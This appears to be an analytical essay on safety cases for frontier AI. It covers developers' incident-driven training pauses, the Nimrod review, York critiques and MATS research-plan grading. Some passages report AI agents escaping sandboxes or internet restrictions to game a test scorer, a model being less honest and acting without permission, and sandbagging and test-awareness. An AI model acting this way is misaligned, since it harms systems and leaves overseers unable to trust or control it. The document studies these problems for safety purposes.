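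In a 2025 footnote, Anthropic said that staff could use a new model on a small scale before its assessment was complete, provided that people closely supervised anything with real-world effects. However, staff who believe a test is sealed have no reason to think this condition applies. Anthropic also acknowledged that year that its experimental agents were likely to have wider powers and less monitoring than its standard tools, and suggested building monitoring systems for them.

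OpenAI's published rules were mostly narrower. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes how the company assesses severe risks from models it has released and, "in some cases", from models it uses internally.

The incidents show a limit in arguments built around dangerous goals. METR thought the main motive for the attack on Hugging Face was to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. A model with no lasting goal of harming people could therefore still cause real damage while trying to do well on a test, and Anthropic's third claim would not rule that out. The incidents don't refute Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4, which is an older and weaker model.

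### Incidents, thresholds and pauses

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks. Staff observed failures that the existing tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) names the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability as the triggers. OpenAI had defined that level in advance in its Preparedness Framework, so the threshold probably contributed to the decision.

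It is hard to say how much the breach contributed. OpenAI also cited rapid progress in its internal research, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company denied acting solely because of the breach. Such a threshold also differs from a premise because it indicates when a model has become more dangerous, but not whether the test environment will hold.

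Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI made two more decisions in September, according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It paused training on its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Separately, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The model was less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission.

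Incidents prompted most of these pauses, but the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra came from planned testing. OpenAI explained these decisions by citing incidents, thresholds and test results, not a failed premise in a safety argument. It had not yet made safety arguments a condition of training.

### A safety case before training continues

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because rigorous arguments are harder to make about AI than about aviation or nuclear power.

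The argument would have to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes how the company would use it:

- Somebody from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
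- If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
- If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, a plan to pause all the affected runs takes effect immediately.

The last rule is a commitment to act when a premise fails, which most of the assumption lists in earlier cases lack. The dissenting report also makes someone responsible for finding premises that the authors left out. In June 2026, a colleague with that task might have asked what evidence showed that the test environments were sealed.

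The proposal has gaps too. The people with a veto all work for the company that wants to train the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. Mowshowitz was unsure whether the measures would be enough, but thought fully implementing them would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice.

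OpenAI reported in November that it had introduced safety cases. It writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now thinks developers should train frontier models without any live internet access. It also now states the premise that failed in July, that its containment holds, and tests it by having its strongest models repeatedly attack that containment.

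OpenAI's new argument relies on four layers of protection, so that if one fails, the others can limit the harm. As with Nanda's theories of impact, having several layers helps much less if they share a weakness, and these layers share a reliance on automation. Help Net Security reports that automated systems investigate the alerts and that OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. The argument therefore depends partly on whether OpenAI can trust the models it uses for defense.

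## The Nimrod aircraft and the objections of safety engineers

The industries that developed safety cases have also seen them fail. One of the worst failures involved the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that Britain's Royal Air Force had flown for about 30 years. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had finished a safety case for the Nimrod about 18 months earlier.

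The British government commissioned the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Leaking fuel had caught fire on an exposed hot pipe. This danger had been in the aircraft's design for decades, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

### How the safety case was made

The Ministry of Defence gave most of the work on the Nimrod safety case to the manufacturer, BAE Systems. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts from the review in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). Haddon-Cave (2017) later recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base had helped to write the safety case, and very few of them knew it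 existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session.

According to the review's summary, reposted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The company had not properly resolved the hazard that destroyed XV230. The safety case also did not address the lack of fire suppression where fuel and very hot pipes were close together. Anyone who compared the list of hazards with the safety case's conclusion could have seen that the conclusion did not follow.

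### "Safe anyway"

The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The review found that this assumption fatally undermined the safety case and turned its preparation into a box-ticking exercise.

Thirty years without an accident is weak evidence about rare accidents. If a fleet suffers a certain kind of fire at random, once every 30 years on average, the chance that it has none in its first 30 years is e⁻¹, or about 37%. Even if the average is one fire every ten years, the chance is e⁻³, or about 5%. The Nimrod's record was also partly out of date, because by 2006 the aircraft were older and the RAF had been using them heavily in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

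AI developers and their reviewers can make the same mistake. When METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4 posed a low risk, it relied partly on experience with earlier models. In AI, a good record quickly becomes weaker evidence, because each new model can do things that earlier models could not.

### What the document failed

The clearest failure of the Nimrod safety case was that it required no action if a premise was false. BAE Systems could hand over the document with hazards unresolved, and officials could accept it.

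The Nimrod safety case also did not show what its argument depended on. The most important premise, that a long record proved the aircraft safe, was a background belief that nobody had to defend. Haddon-Cave found a related weakness in military safety cases generally, in which minor hazards received as much attention as catastrophic ones.

The other two tests give a mixed result. Engineers could have checked the fatal hazard by looking at where the fuel and the hot pipe were, but BAE Systems did not involve the people who knew the aircraft best. The safety case listed fairly specific hazards but drew the vague conclusion that the aircraft was safe. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety engineers at the University of York, advised that safety cases instead argue that "the risks are controlled" and identify where more work is needed.

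### From safety cases to risk cases

Haddon-Cave made 90 recommendations, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. He wanted the Ministry of Defence to keep safety cases but stop outsourcing them. Each type of aircraft would have a single concise document. The regulator would own it and keep it up to date throughout the aircraft's life, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. He also proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", to focus attention on managing risk rather than assuming safety.

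He described the existing regime as a culture of "paper safety", in which people produced documents instead of making equipment safe. Many of his complaints had been made before. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard that safety cases were bureaucratic and that operators wrote them mainly to satisfy regulations. A railway inspector told the inquiry that hiring consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective".

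### What the York researchers object to

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the practice behind it. They have three main objections.

One objection is that AI safety cases justify a decision after the fact. They typically take a finished model and argue that it is safe to deploy because tests found nothing seriously wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in testing. For AI, such decisions could include removing information about dangerous weapons from the training data, or considering the risks of a new model design before building it.

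The attack on Hugging Face supports this objection, because it began during a test that a safety case for deployment would not have covered. OpenAI's later proposal to require safety cases for training runs would partly achieve what the York researchers want.

They also object that AI researchers do too little to identify hazards. Safety engineers begin by listing the possible sources of harm, then assess how likely and severe the harm would be, and work to remove or reduce it. AI safety cases often start from a few catastrophes instead. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a catastrophe as involving billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether giving a system the wrong goal counts as a hazard only once the damage reaches that level, and who decides.

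This objection is partly unfair, because Clymer and colleagues modelled their framework on failure modes and effects analysis, an established engineering method for working out how parts of a system could fail and what would happen next. But a framework is only an instruction to look for hazards, and somebody still has to carry it out for each model.

The standard methods also work poorly for extreme risks. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would seem to be infinite. They suggest the British principle of making risks "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a developer can stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth. But this doesn't remove the difficulty, because if the harm were infinite, no precaution that made it less likely would be too expensive.

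Their third objection is that safety cases written this way could become paper safety. They do not accuse AI researchers of intending this, and they praise the rigour of many of the tests.

### Thirteen documents and a borrowed justification

The York researchers support their critique with a list of 13 documents, including the debate sketch, two companies' safety policies and several templates. Five of the documents come at least partly from the UK AI Security Institute. The York researchers say that all 13 draw on safety engineering in some form. They also say that none of the work on alignment safety cases has been formally peer reviewed, probably because the field moves so quickly.

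They describe the list as illustrative, so it can't show how common each fault is. It also omits Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, which would probably have strengthened their first objection, since the model was already in use.

The early papers justified using safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues argue, as a more general criticism, that this justification fails if AI researchers don't also adopt the methods those industries use. That is a fair criticism of the justification, but it doesn't show that an unfamiliar kind of safety case is useless, since a new method could still work for other reasons.

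### A template for arguing that a model can't help hackers

The York researchers take one of their examples from *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), in which Goemans, Buhl and colleagues show how a developer could argue that a model isn't capable enough to cause unacceptable cyber risk. The template was meant to make explicit an argument that developers were already relying on whenever they cited capability test results.

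The template uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence, in which an argument explains why smaller claims or evidence support a larger claim. The main claims run as follows:

1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it.
2. This is true of both conventional attacks and novel ones, meaning attacks unlike any seen before.
3. For conventional attacks, the model does not enable even the easiest harmful scenarios. For example, it can't help a person without technical skills find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could.
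4. The model scores below set thresholds on proxy tasks for each scenario. These are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system.
5. The tasks and thresholds are a good guide to what the model could do in the real world.
6. The testers saw the model's best performance. They tried hard enough to bring it out, and the model was not "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly.

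Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the argument could fail. Commercial pressure might lead testers to choose tasks that the model is bad at. A hostile government might use a secret collection of software flaws to train the model to a higher standard than the testers had reached. They suggest setting the thresholds cautiously to allow for this.

Goemans and colleagues assume three claims without giving evidence. The first, that conventional and novel attacks together cover all attacks, is true by definition. The second is that tasks and thresholds are the only things that matter when judging the proxy tasks, and the third is that too little effort and sandbagging are the only important ways to underestimate a model. A developer would have to defend the second and third, because they are not true by definition. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that showing an analysis is complete may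 be the central difficulty for AI safety cases.

Other premises have become less plausible. In 2024, they thought leading models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to behave better in tests, which requires some of the same abilities as sandbagging, though it isn't sandbagging. They also left AI systems that act on their own for later research, calling the necessary capabilities speculative. The attack on Hugging Face, which no human attacker directed, shows that such capabilities now exist.

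### The claim without an argument

The York researchers single out the claim they quote as "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", and object that the template supports it with evidence but no argument. The evidence is that somebody is monitoring the model and the wider world for new attacks, that the developer will revise the safety case if one appears, and that the developer has an emergency procedure for taking the model offline.

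Writing out the missing argument for the novel-attack claim shows that the evidence supports only a weaker claim. Monitoring and emergency plans can't show that a model poses no risk of a new kind of attack. At best, they show that the developer would notice one and respond before it did too much damage. The omission therefore affects more than notation, although the York researchers' own example, which uses GSN, also attaches evidence directly to its lowest claims.

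For that weaker claim to hold, monitoring has to detect the attack in time, and the developer has to be willing and able to withdraw the model. Goemans and colleagues identify reasons to doubt both. Harm could occur faster than anyone can react, and a company has strong incentives not to shut down its own product. If the model's weights are public, other people have copies, so the company can't effectively take it offline. The template records these doubts but leaves developers to deal with them, so the York researchers have found the part that most needs work.

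### The York researchers' own example

As an alternative, Feakins and colleagues sketch an argument that an AI system will not lead to catastrophe. They examine two hazardous events. In one, the system helps someone obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the other, it is "deceptively aligned", meaning it only appears to share its developers' aims.

For each event, the developer has to show that it has adequate controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. To limit the model's help with weapons, for example, the developer filters the training data, trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, restricts access to verified users and monitors what the model produces. This approach shows more clearly than the cyber template which earlier decisions made a model safer. It also gives the developer a chance at each stage to find problems before the next stage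 begins.

However, the example doesn't show that the method can produce a convincing argument. The evidence in the published version consists of placeholders, such as an "X%" decrease in harmful answers, and the York researchers don't say how large X must be. They also offer a choice between two definitions of deceptive alignment, and describe this hazard as less certain than the other one.

Much of the evidence against deceptive alignment would come from tests of the model's behaviour and reasoning. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, as implying that a training method can reduce the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. As with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a lower rate might only mean that the model recognises tests. The example includes a check for this, but again without specifying an acceptable level. Covering a model's whole life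 gives developers more places to look for this problem but no method for solving it.

### Does arguing for safety bias the author?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research raised a different worry in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025). He argued that writing a safety case would probably have "bad epistemic effects on researchers", because it requires them to argue that a model is safe. Someone with that task may look harder for reassuring evidence than for signs of danger. Haddon-Cave had made a similar complaint about military safety cases, which he thought were written to confirm that equipment was safe rather than to find out why it might not be.

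Greenblatt also doubts that companies will write good safety cases. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* suggests that a strong safety case for very capable AI might have to show that the company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe over its lifetime was below 0.25%. Greenblatt thinks companies are unlikely to reach a high standard within about four years, or to slow down on their own if they can't. In that situation, he would rather they collect and publish evidence about the risks.

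A reader on Redwood Research's blog replied that calling the document a risk report would make little difference, because the name would not give its writers enough reason to discuss extreme dangers more than they already do. Anthropic's experience gives this reply some support. Its 2025 document was called a risk report, but it still took questions from METR to uncover the mistaken premise about training. An outside reviewer with the power to demand answers may therefore matter more than the document's title. Kelly similarly warned in 2008 that a safety case needs people skilled enough to challenge it as well as people to write it, and that the challengers are often missing.

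Joshua Clymer, the lead author of the 2024 framework, thinks most of the value of safety cases will come from clearer thinking. According to *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, he said that working on them had alerted him to failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to happen in use. For example, one copy of a model might turn against people and then persuade all the other copies to do the same. This led him to think developers will need a variety of models that are unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

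Clymer nevertheless agrees with Greenblatt that risk reports are better for near-term policy, and thinks publishing full safety cases is more work than it is worth. They differ mainly on how writing a safety case affects the people who write it. Clymer's example shows that it can draw a researcher's attention to danger, while Greenblatt predicts that in practice it will more often draw attention away from it. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same evidence about a model, asking one for a safety case and the other for a risk report, and comparing the dangers each group missed.

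The York researchers regard Greenblatt's criticism as a version of their own. They think a proper safety case already requires developers to gather evidence about risks throughout development. This would help prevent reassuring arguments written at the last minute, but people who gather evidence for years can be biased too.

In 2024, AISI wanted to work on safety cases despite the obstacles because it thought stronger models might need other kinds of argument than tests of dangerous capabilities, which were enough for models too weak to cause certain severe harms. Each developer could also build a safety case to suit its own methods. AISI saw deep disagreement among researchers as a reason to begin early, because people can look for flaws in a detailed public sketch more easily than in a general argument. It wanted the work to include red teams, which try to break a safety measure, and "countercases",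 which argue that a system is unsafe. Both would help with the bias that Greenblatt describes.

Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at the institute developed its approach further in *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (2025). Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that this paper discusses steps during development, but find the discussion too brief. They object to its proposal for a separate safety case for pretraining, because decisions at one stage of a model's development affect the others. They also criticise it for implying that arguments about a company's safety culture matter only for less capable systems. The Nimrod case supports this last criticism, because the belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" was a failure of culture.

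### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

The York researchers' critique assumes that established safety engineering works, but there is little direct evidence for this. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) write that there is "little empirical evidence for the efficacy of safety cases", and that risk is by nature hard to study empirically. They also write that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective and that the method is recognised best practice in the UK. Practitioners know the work well, but their confidence can be misplaced, as it was among the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case.

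Major accidents are so rare that even a large benefit from safety cases would be hard to detect. Suppose an industry has one major accident every ten years on average, and safety cases halve that rate. Over 30 years, it would then average 1.5 accidents instead of three. The chance of at most one accident in that period is about 56% if safety cases work this well and about 20% if they do nothing, so seeing so few would be modest evidence in their favour. In practice the evidence would be weaker still, because industries often adopt safety cases after an accident, when they are also changing their equipment, training and regulation.

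Widespread use is not much better evidence. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case written in GSN. This shows that the armed forces were willing to use the notation after the Nimrod disaster, but not that their aircraft became safer. Habli and Kelly have themselves warned that a diagram of this kind can create an "illusion of truth".

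The Nimrod is equally weak evidence against the method, since it is a single example of a badly prepared safety case. Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" eight years after his review. According to the York researchers, the Ministry of Defence has since reviewed and rejected his alternative, risk cases.

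## Research plans graded at the MATS fellowship

Most of the evidence so far comes from single teams describing their own documents. More systematic evidence comes from MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for 10 to 12 weeks. Since 2023 it has required fellows to write a research plan with a threat model and a theory of change, and graders have scored the plans. By 2026 each cohort had about 120 fellows.

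### The assignment

MATS's *Research Plan* (2024) contains the instructions for the summer 2024 cohort. Fellows had to write a plan of two to five pages, which MATS expected to take five to eight hours. They had to describe a plausible way that AGI could cause harm, explain how their project might reduce that risk and how it might fail, and justify choosing that project. They also had to outline their experiments and outputs, and what they might do after the programme.

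Graders awarded points in three sections:

| Section | Points | What graders looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | 20 | How much the project could matter, how feasible it is and how neglected the area is |
| Theory of change | 40 | A reasonable route from the research to lower risk, key assumptions, possible failures and misuse, clear reasoning |
| Planned activities | 40 | Specific, measurable and achievable work with a timeline |

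Fellows earned marks for stating their key assumptions, an incentive most researchers don't have. But graders checked only whether the activities were specific and measurable, not whether the assumptions were, so a fellow could probably get full marks for an assumption that nobody can check. Fellows also had to plan for failures and consider how their timeline would change if the research went badly, but they didn't have to name a result that would make them drop the project.

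The exercise also has two aims that can conflict. MATS wanted fellows to evaluate their projects critically and to learn to explain the importance of their research "persuasively and tactfully" to funders. Greenblatt's worry about safety cases applies here too, since someone who has to argue for a project may look less hard for reasons to abandon it.

### Most of the choosing happens earlier

According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, plans that winter were due halfway through the research phase, after fellows had been working for weeks. Mentors most often "shaped" their fellows' projects, and some assigned topics or presented a list. The mentor Neel Nanda admitted ten fellows based largely on a two-week research sprint. They continued with their sprint projects, so they had chosen a project before the research phase began.

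The plan therefore mostly justifies a choice of project that fellows have already made, but it can still inform what they do next. In its 2025 call for applicants, *Apply to MATS 8.0*, the programme said the plan would guide fellows' work for the rest of their time there, and many fellows later apply for an extension of several months.

MATS makes a larger choice when it selects mentors, because that affects what fellows can work on before any of them has written a plan. One of its main criteria is how much it expects a mentor's agenda to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. After the winter of 2023–24, when 52% of the final presentations featured interpretability research, MATS planned to reduce interpretability's share of its portfolio.

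### A median of 76 and a gain of 1.25

Ten former fellows graded the research plans from the winter 2023–24 cohort of 63 fellows. The median total was 76/100, with medians of 15/20 for the threat model and 32/40 each for the theory of change and the planned activities. In its retrospective, MATS interpreted this as a sign that most fellows could write an effective research plan. That is a reasonable reading, but a high grade doesn't show that the fellow chose the project.

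Fellows also rated their own theory of change from 1 to 10 at the start and end of the programme. A 5 meant having a rough picture of the risks but a weaker understanding of which research would help most. A 10 meant having a strongly developed theory of change that informed their current direction. The average rose by 1.25 points, the smallest of four gains, behind research taste (1.35), technical depth (1.53) and breadth of knowledge (1.93).

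The plan was only one possible cause of that gain. The fellows also had mentors, a workshop on theories of change, and seven weekly discussions on questions such as how to prioritise AI safety research. (More than half of the fellows would have preferred fewer discussions.) Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much the plan contributed. The measured gain may also be lower than the real one, because people who learn what a good theory of change involves may realise they had overrated themselves at the start. MATS suggested this explanation for fellows whose ratings of their depth or breadth fell.

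The evidence that the exercise helped fellows apply for money is better. At the start, 69% felt unconfident or very unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident or very confident. MATS attributed the improvement in grant writing to the plan, which it had modelled on a grant application, and to the related workshops.

### Do good plans go with good research?

MATS (2026), an unsigned collection of 31 analyses from May 2026, compares plan scores with fellows' later performance. It is meant to inform how the programme selects its autumn 2026 cohort. It draws on detailed internal data but is not on the programme's own website. Public posts support some of the background. For example, MATS (2025) reported 98 fellows in the eighth cohort, the same number that appears in the comparison with mentors' ratings. However, the comparison with publications includes 100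 fellows from that cohort, which is hard to explain. No public source confirms the correlations, so they are provisional.

MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (both abbreviations refer to the research plan) makes the comparison using rank correlations, which measure how closely two scores rank people in the same order. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

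| Cohort | Fellows | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 72 | +0.23 | −0.002 to +0.44 |
| Eighth | 98 | +0.11 | −0.09 to +0.30 |
| Ninth | 86 | +0.06 | −0.15 to +0.27 |

The intervals in the last column, which are not part of the analysis, can be calculated with a standard method called the Fisher transformation. It converts a correlation ρ into z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n people. For the seventh cohort, z is 0.234 and the standard error is 1/√69, or 0.120. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range from −0.002 to 0.470, which converts back to correlations from −0.002 to 0.44.

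So the confidence interval for even the largest correlation just includes zero. According to the analysis, the correlations decrease across cohorts, but this could easily be chance. If the true correlation never changed, a gap at least as large as the one between the seventh and ninth cohorts would appear more than a quarter of the time.

Across the three cohorts combined, plan grades and mentor ratings have a weak correlation of about 0.13, with an interval from roughly 0 to 0.25. At that correlation, if two fellows were picked at random, the one with the better-graded plan would also have the better mentor rating about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

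Even this estimate is doubtful, for two reasons. Teams can submit a single plan, so some fellows share a score and the sample contains less information than its size suggests. In 2024, MATS also told fellows to assume their mentor would read the plan and consider it when evaluating them. If mentors in later cohorts did the same, some of the correlation may reflect their opinions of the plans.

Plan scores were no better at predicting publications. The correlations ranged from −0.04 to +0.08, each with a margin of error of about ±0.2. They are indistinguishable from zero, though MATS calls them "modest but generally positive". The paper count was also early, since the eighth cohort had finished only in August 2025 and the ninth came later.

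### Why the exercise could still be useful

These results are a good reason not to judge researchers by their plan scores, but they are much weaker evidence about whether writing a plan helps.

The correlations use the total score, and under the 2024 rubric the theory of change accounted for only 40 of the 100 points, the same as the planned activities. The rubrics also changed between cohorts. The ninth cohort's rubric was the most ambitious, and the analysis suggests that it may have measured something mentors weren't rating, such as how much the work would reduce risk from AI.

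Mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, according to MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*. These ratings mostly rise and fall together, which suggests that mentors form one overall impression. A closer test would compare the theory-of-change section of a fellow's research plan with the mentor's rating of that fellow's theory of change. MATS collected both in winter 2023–24, when the mentors' ratings averaged 7.0 out of 10.

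Noise in the scores also pushes correlations towards zero. If only half of the variation in each score reflects real differences between fellows, a true correlation of 0.26 would be measured as 0.13. Uneven effort is one likely source of noise. In summer 2023, some fellows neglected the plan because they already had funding or did not want an extension, and some mentors encouraged them to focus on their research instead.

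A more basic problem is that a correlation can't show whether writing a plan improves research, because every fellow wrote one. If the exercise made every fellow's research 10% better, the fellows would stay in the same order and the correlation would not change. Measuring that benefit requires a comparison with fellows who did not write a plan, or who wrote it at a different time.

Neither outcome shows whether anyone chose differently. Suppose one fellow writes down an assumption, sees that it is probably false and switches projects halfway through, while another never questions the same assumption and finishes a paper on time. The first fellow has used the plan as intended, but the second will probably have more publications and may well get a higher rating for execution. MATS's analysis recommends keeping the plan as a "forcing function" for fellows and using mentors' ratings to judge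 how well they did. The evidence fits this recommendation but doesn't show that the plan forces any useful thinking.

### A "theory of change" score with no theory in it

MATS also gave applicants to the summer 2026 programme a "theory of change" score from 0 to 100, based on how closely their ranking of a set of AI risks matched a reference ranking. Applicants did not have to explain how any research would reduce risk. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* presents the score as one way to find out whether applicants were working on AI safety "for the right reasons".

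About 2,200 people applied. The research streams, each led by one or more mentors, ranked the applicants they wanted, and most offers went to people near the top of those lists. Of the applicants in the bottom fifth by theory-of-change score, 3.8% were ranked by at least one stream, compared with 15.1% of those in the top fifth. A randomly chosen ranked applicant would have a higher theory-of-change score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 65% of the time, or 61% among empirical applicants who reached the final stage.

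MATS recommends keeping the question, which it describes as an effective, low-effort screen. A screen is useful because staff can't carefully read thousands of essays, and a very low score may identify people who know little about the field. But if MATS had rejected the lowest-scoring fifth outright, it would have lost about 17 of the roughly 188 applicants whom at least one stream wanted.

The score could also reward agreement over reasoning. An applicant who has read the relevant blog posts, or learned the reference ranking, can reproduce it without understanding it. An applicant with a well-argued case that the field underrates some risk would lose points. If the ranking is wrong, the programme would tend to turn away the people most likely to notice the error.

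The link with selection also doesn't show that the score identifies good researchers. Mentors may share the views behind the reference ranking and prefer applicants who hold them too. There were no mentors' ratings for the 2026 cohort when the analysis appeared. A score that predicts admission does not necessarily predict good work. In an earlier result at the same programme, a coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings among those admitted, perhaps partly because fellows selected partly for high test scores differ less from one another.

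### What funders ask for

MATS designed its plan to resemble an ideal application to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety research. The fund's application also requires applicants to think about their threat model and theory of change. That winter, 42 fellows applied to the fund for money to continue their work, and 30 received grants. The fellows had practised writing theories of change, but these figures don't show whether the fund's decisions depended on that part of the application.

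The UK AI Security Institute also did not explain its choices after helping shortlisted applicants sharpen their theories of change. MATS has said more about how it used the plans. It reported that grades "occasionally" informed decisions about who could stay for the extension, alongside mentors' endorsements and outside funding. In 2025 it also invited ten teams to give talks based on their plans. In both cases, MATS used the plans to help choose between people who had already chosen their projects. Compulsory impact statements in machine learning and public research funding provide evidence on a larger scale.

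### An experiment MATS could run

A programme with 120 fellows could create the parallel comparison that the developers of assumption-based planning lacked, simply by moving a deadline.

On arrival, every fellow would list two or three possible projects and privately record a favourite. MATS would then randomly assign fellows to two groups. The first would write a short threat model, theory of change and assumption list for each project before choosing one. The second would choose first and write about the chosen project halfway through, as fellows do now. The second group would also spend the same amount of time at the start on another task, such as reading papers, so that extra thinking time alone would not explain any difference between the groups.

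The experiment would work only in streams where fellows have a real choice. Fellows who share a project would have to be in the same group. It might be safer to assign whole streams to groups, because fellows talk to each other and mentors could pass on ideas.

The simplest outcome to measure is the share of fellows who end up on a project other than their first favourite. Suppose 20% would switch anyway and writing first raises this to 40%. A study would need about 80 fellows in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, so two cohorts might be enough. If writing first raised the share only to 30%, the study would need about 290 in each group, or five cohorts. Assigning teams or streams rather than individuals would increase these numbers.

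Fellows who switch projects do not necessarily choose better ones, so outside researchers could also rate the chosen projects without knowing which group each fellow was in. However, their ratings would depend on their own untested assumptions about AI, and nobody can directly observe how much risk a project removed. It would be easier to check how early fellows dropped projects because an assumption had failed. If writing first works, more of them should find the flaw in the first week rather than the sixth.

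## Compulsory impact statements in machine learning and public research funding

MATS asks its fellows to explain how their research will reduce risk. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, similarly required every paper to include a statement of its "broader impact", covering possible benefits and harms to society. Britain's public research funders had required something comparable from grant applicants since 2009. NeurIPS dropped its requirement after one year, and the British funders dropped theirs after about a decade.

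### Before the requirement

Influential papers rarely explained how they would benefit society when no one required it. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) read the 100 most cited papers published at NeurIPS and a similar conference, ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They examined each paper's "justificatory chain", the reasoning that leads from a broad goal to the particular project, which is close to a theory of impact.

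| Connection to a societal need | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 68% |
| Stated but not justified | 17% |
| Somewhat justified | 11% |
| Rigorously justified | 4% |

Authors usually justified their work by citing the needs of other machine learning researchers. The papers mentioned harms even less often than benefits. Of the 100 papers, one discussed harms, one mentioned them in passing, and 98 left them out.

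Birhane and colleagues chose highly cited papers because these shape the field, so the percentages may not hold for less cited papers. Conference papers are also short, so authors may leave out a societal purpose they have in mind. The study therefore measures what researchers thought worth including, which is a fair baseline for a rule that required them to include more.

### A median of 138 words

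Most statements were short. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected all 1,898 from the 2020 conference and found a median length of 138 words and a mean of 169, or about seven sentences. The shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, appeared in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, some of whose authors had worked mainly on questions of impact.

NeurIPS let authors opt out of the impact statement if they thought the requirement did not apply to their work, and about 10% did. The rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for papers on applications.

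Ashurst and colleagues also found a synonym of "positive" in 90% of statements, a synonym of "negative" in 80%, and a synonym of "limitation" in 37%. They call these word counts a crude proxy. An author can use the word "negative" without describing a harm, or describe people losing their jobs without using the word. Still, 80% is so far above the 2% found in the earlier papers that the rule almost certainly made authors write about harms more often.

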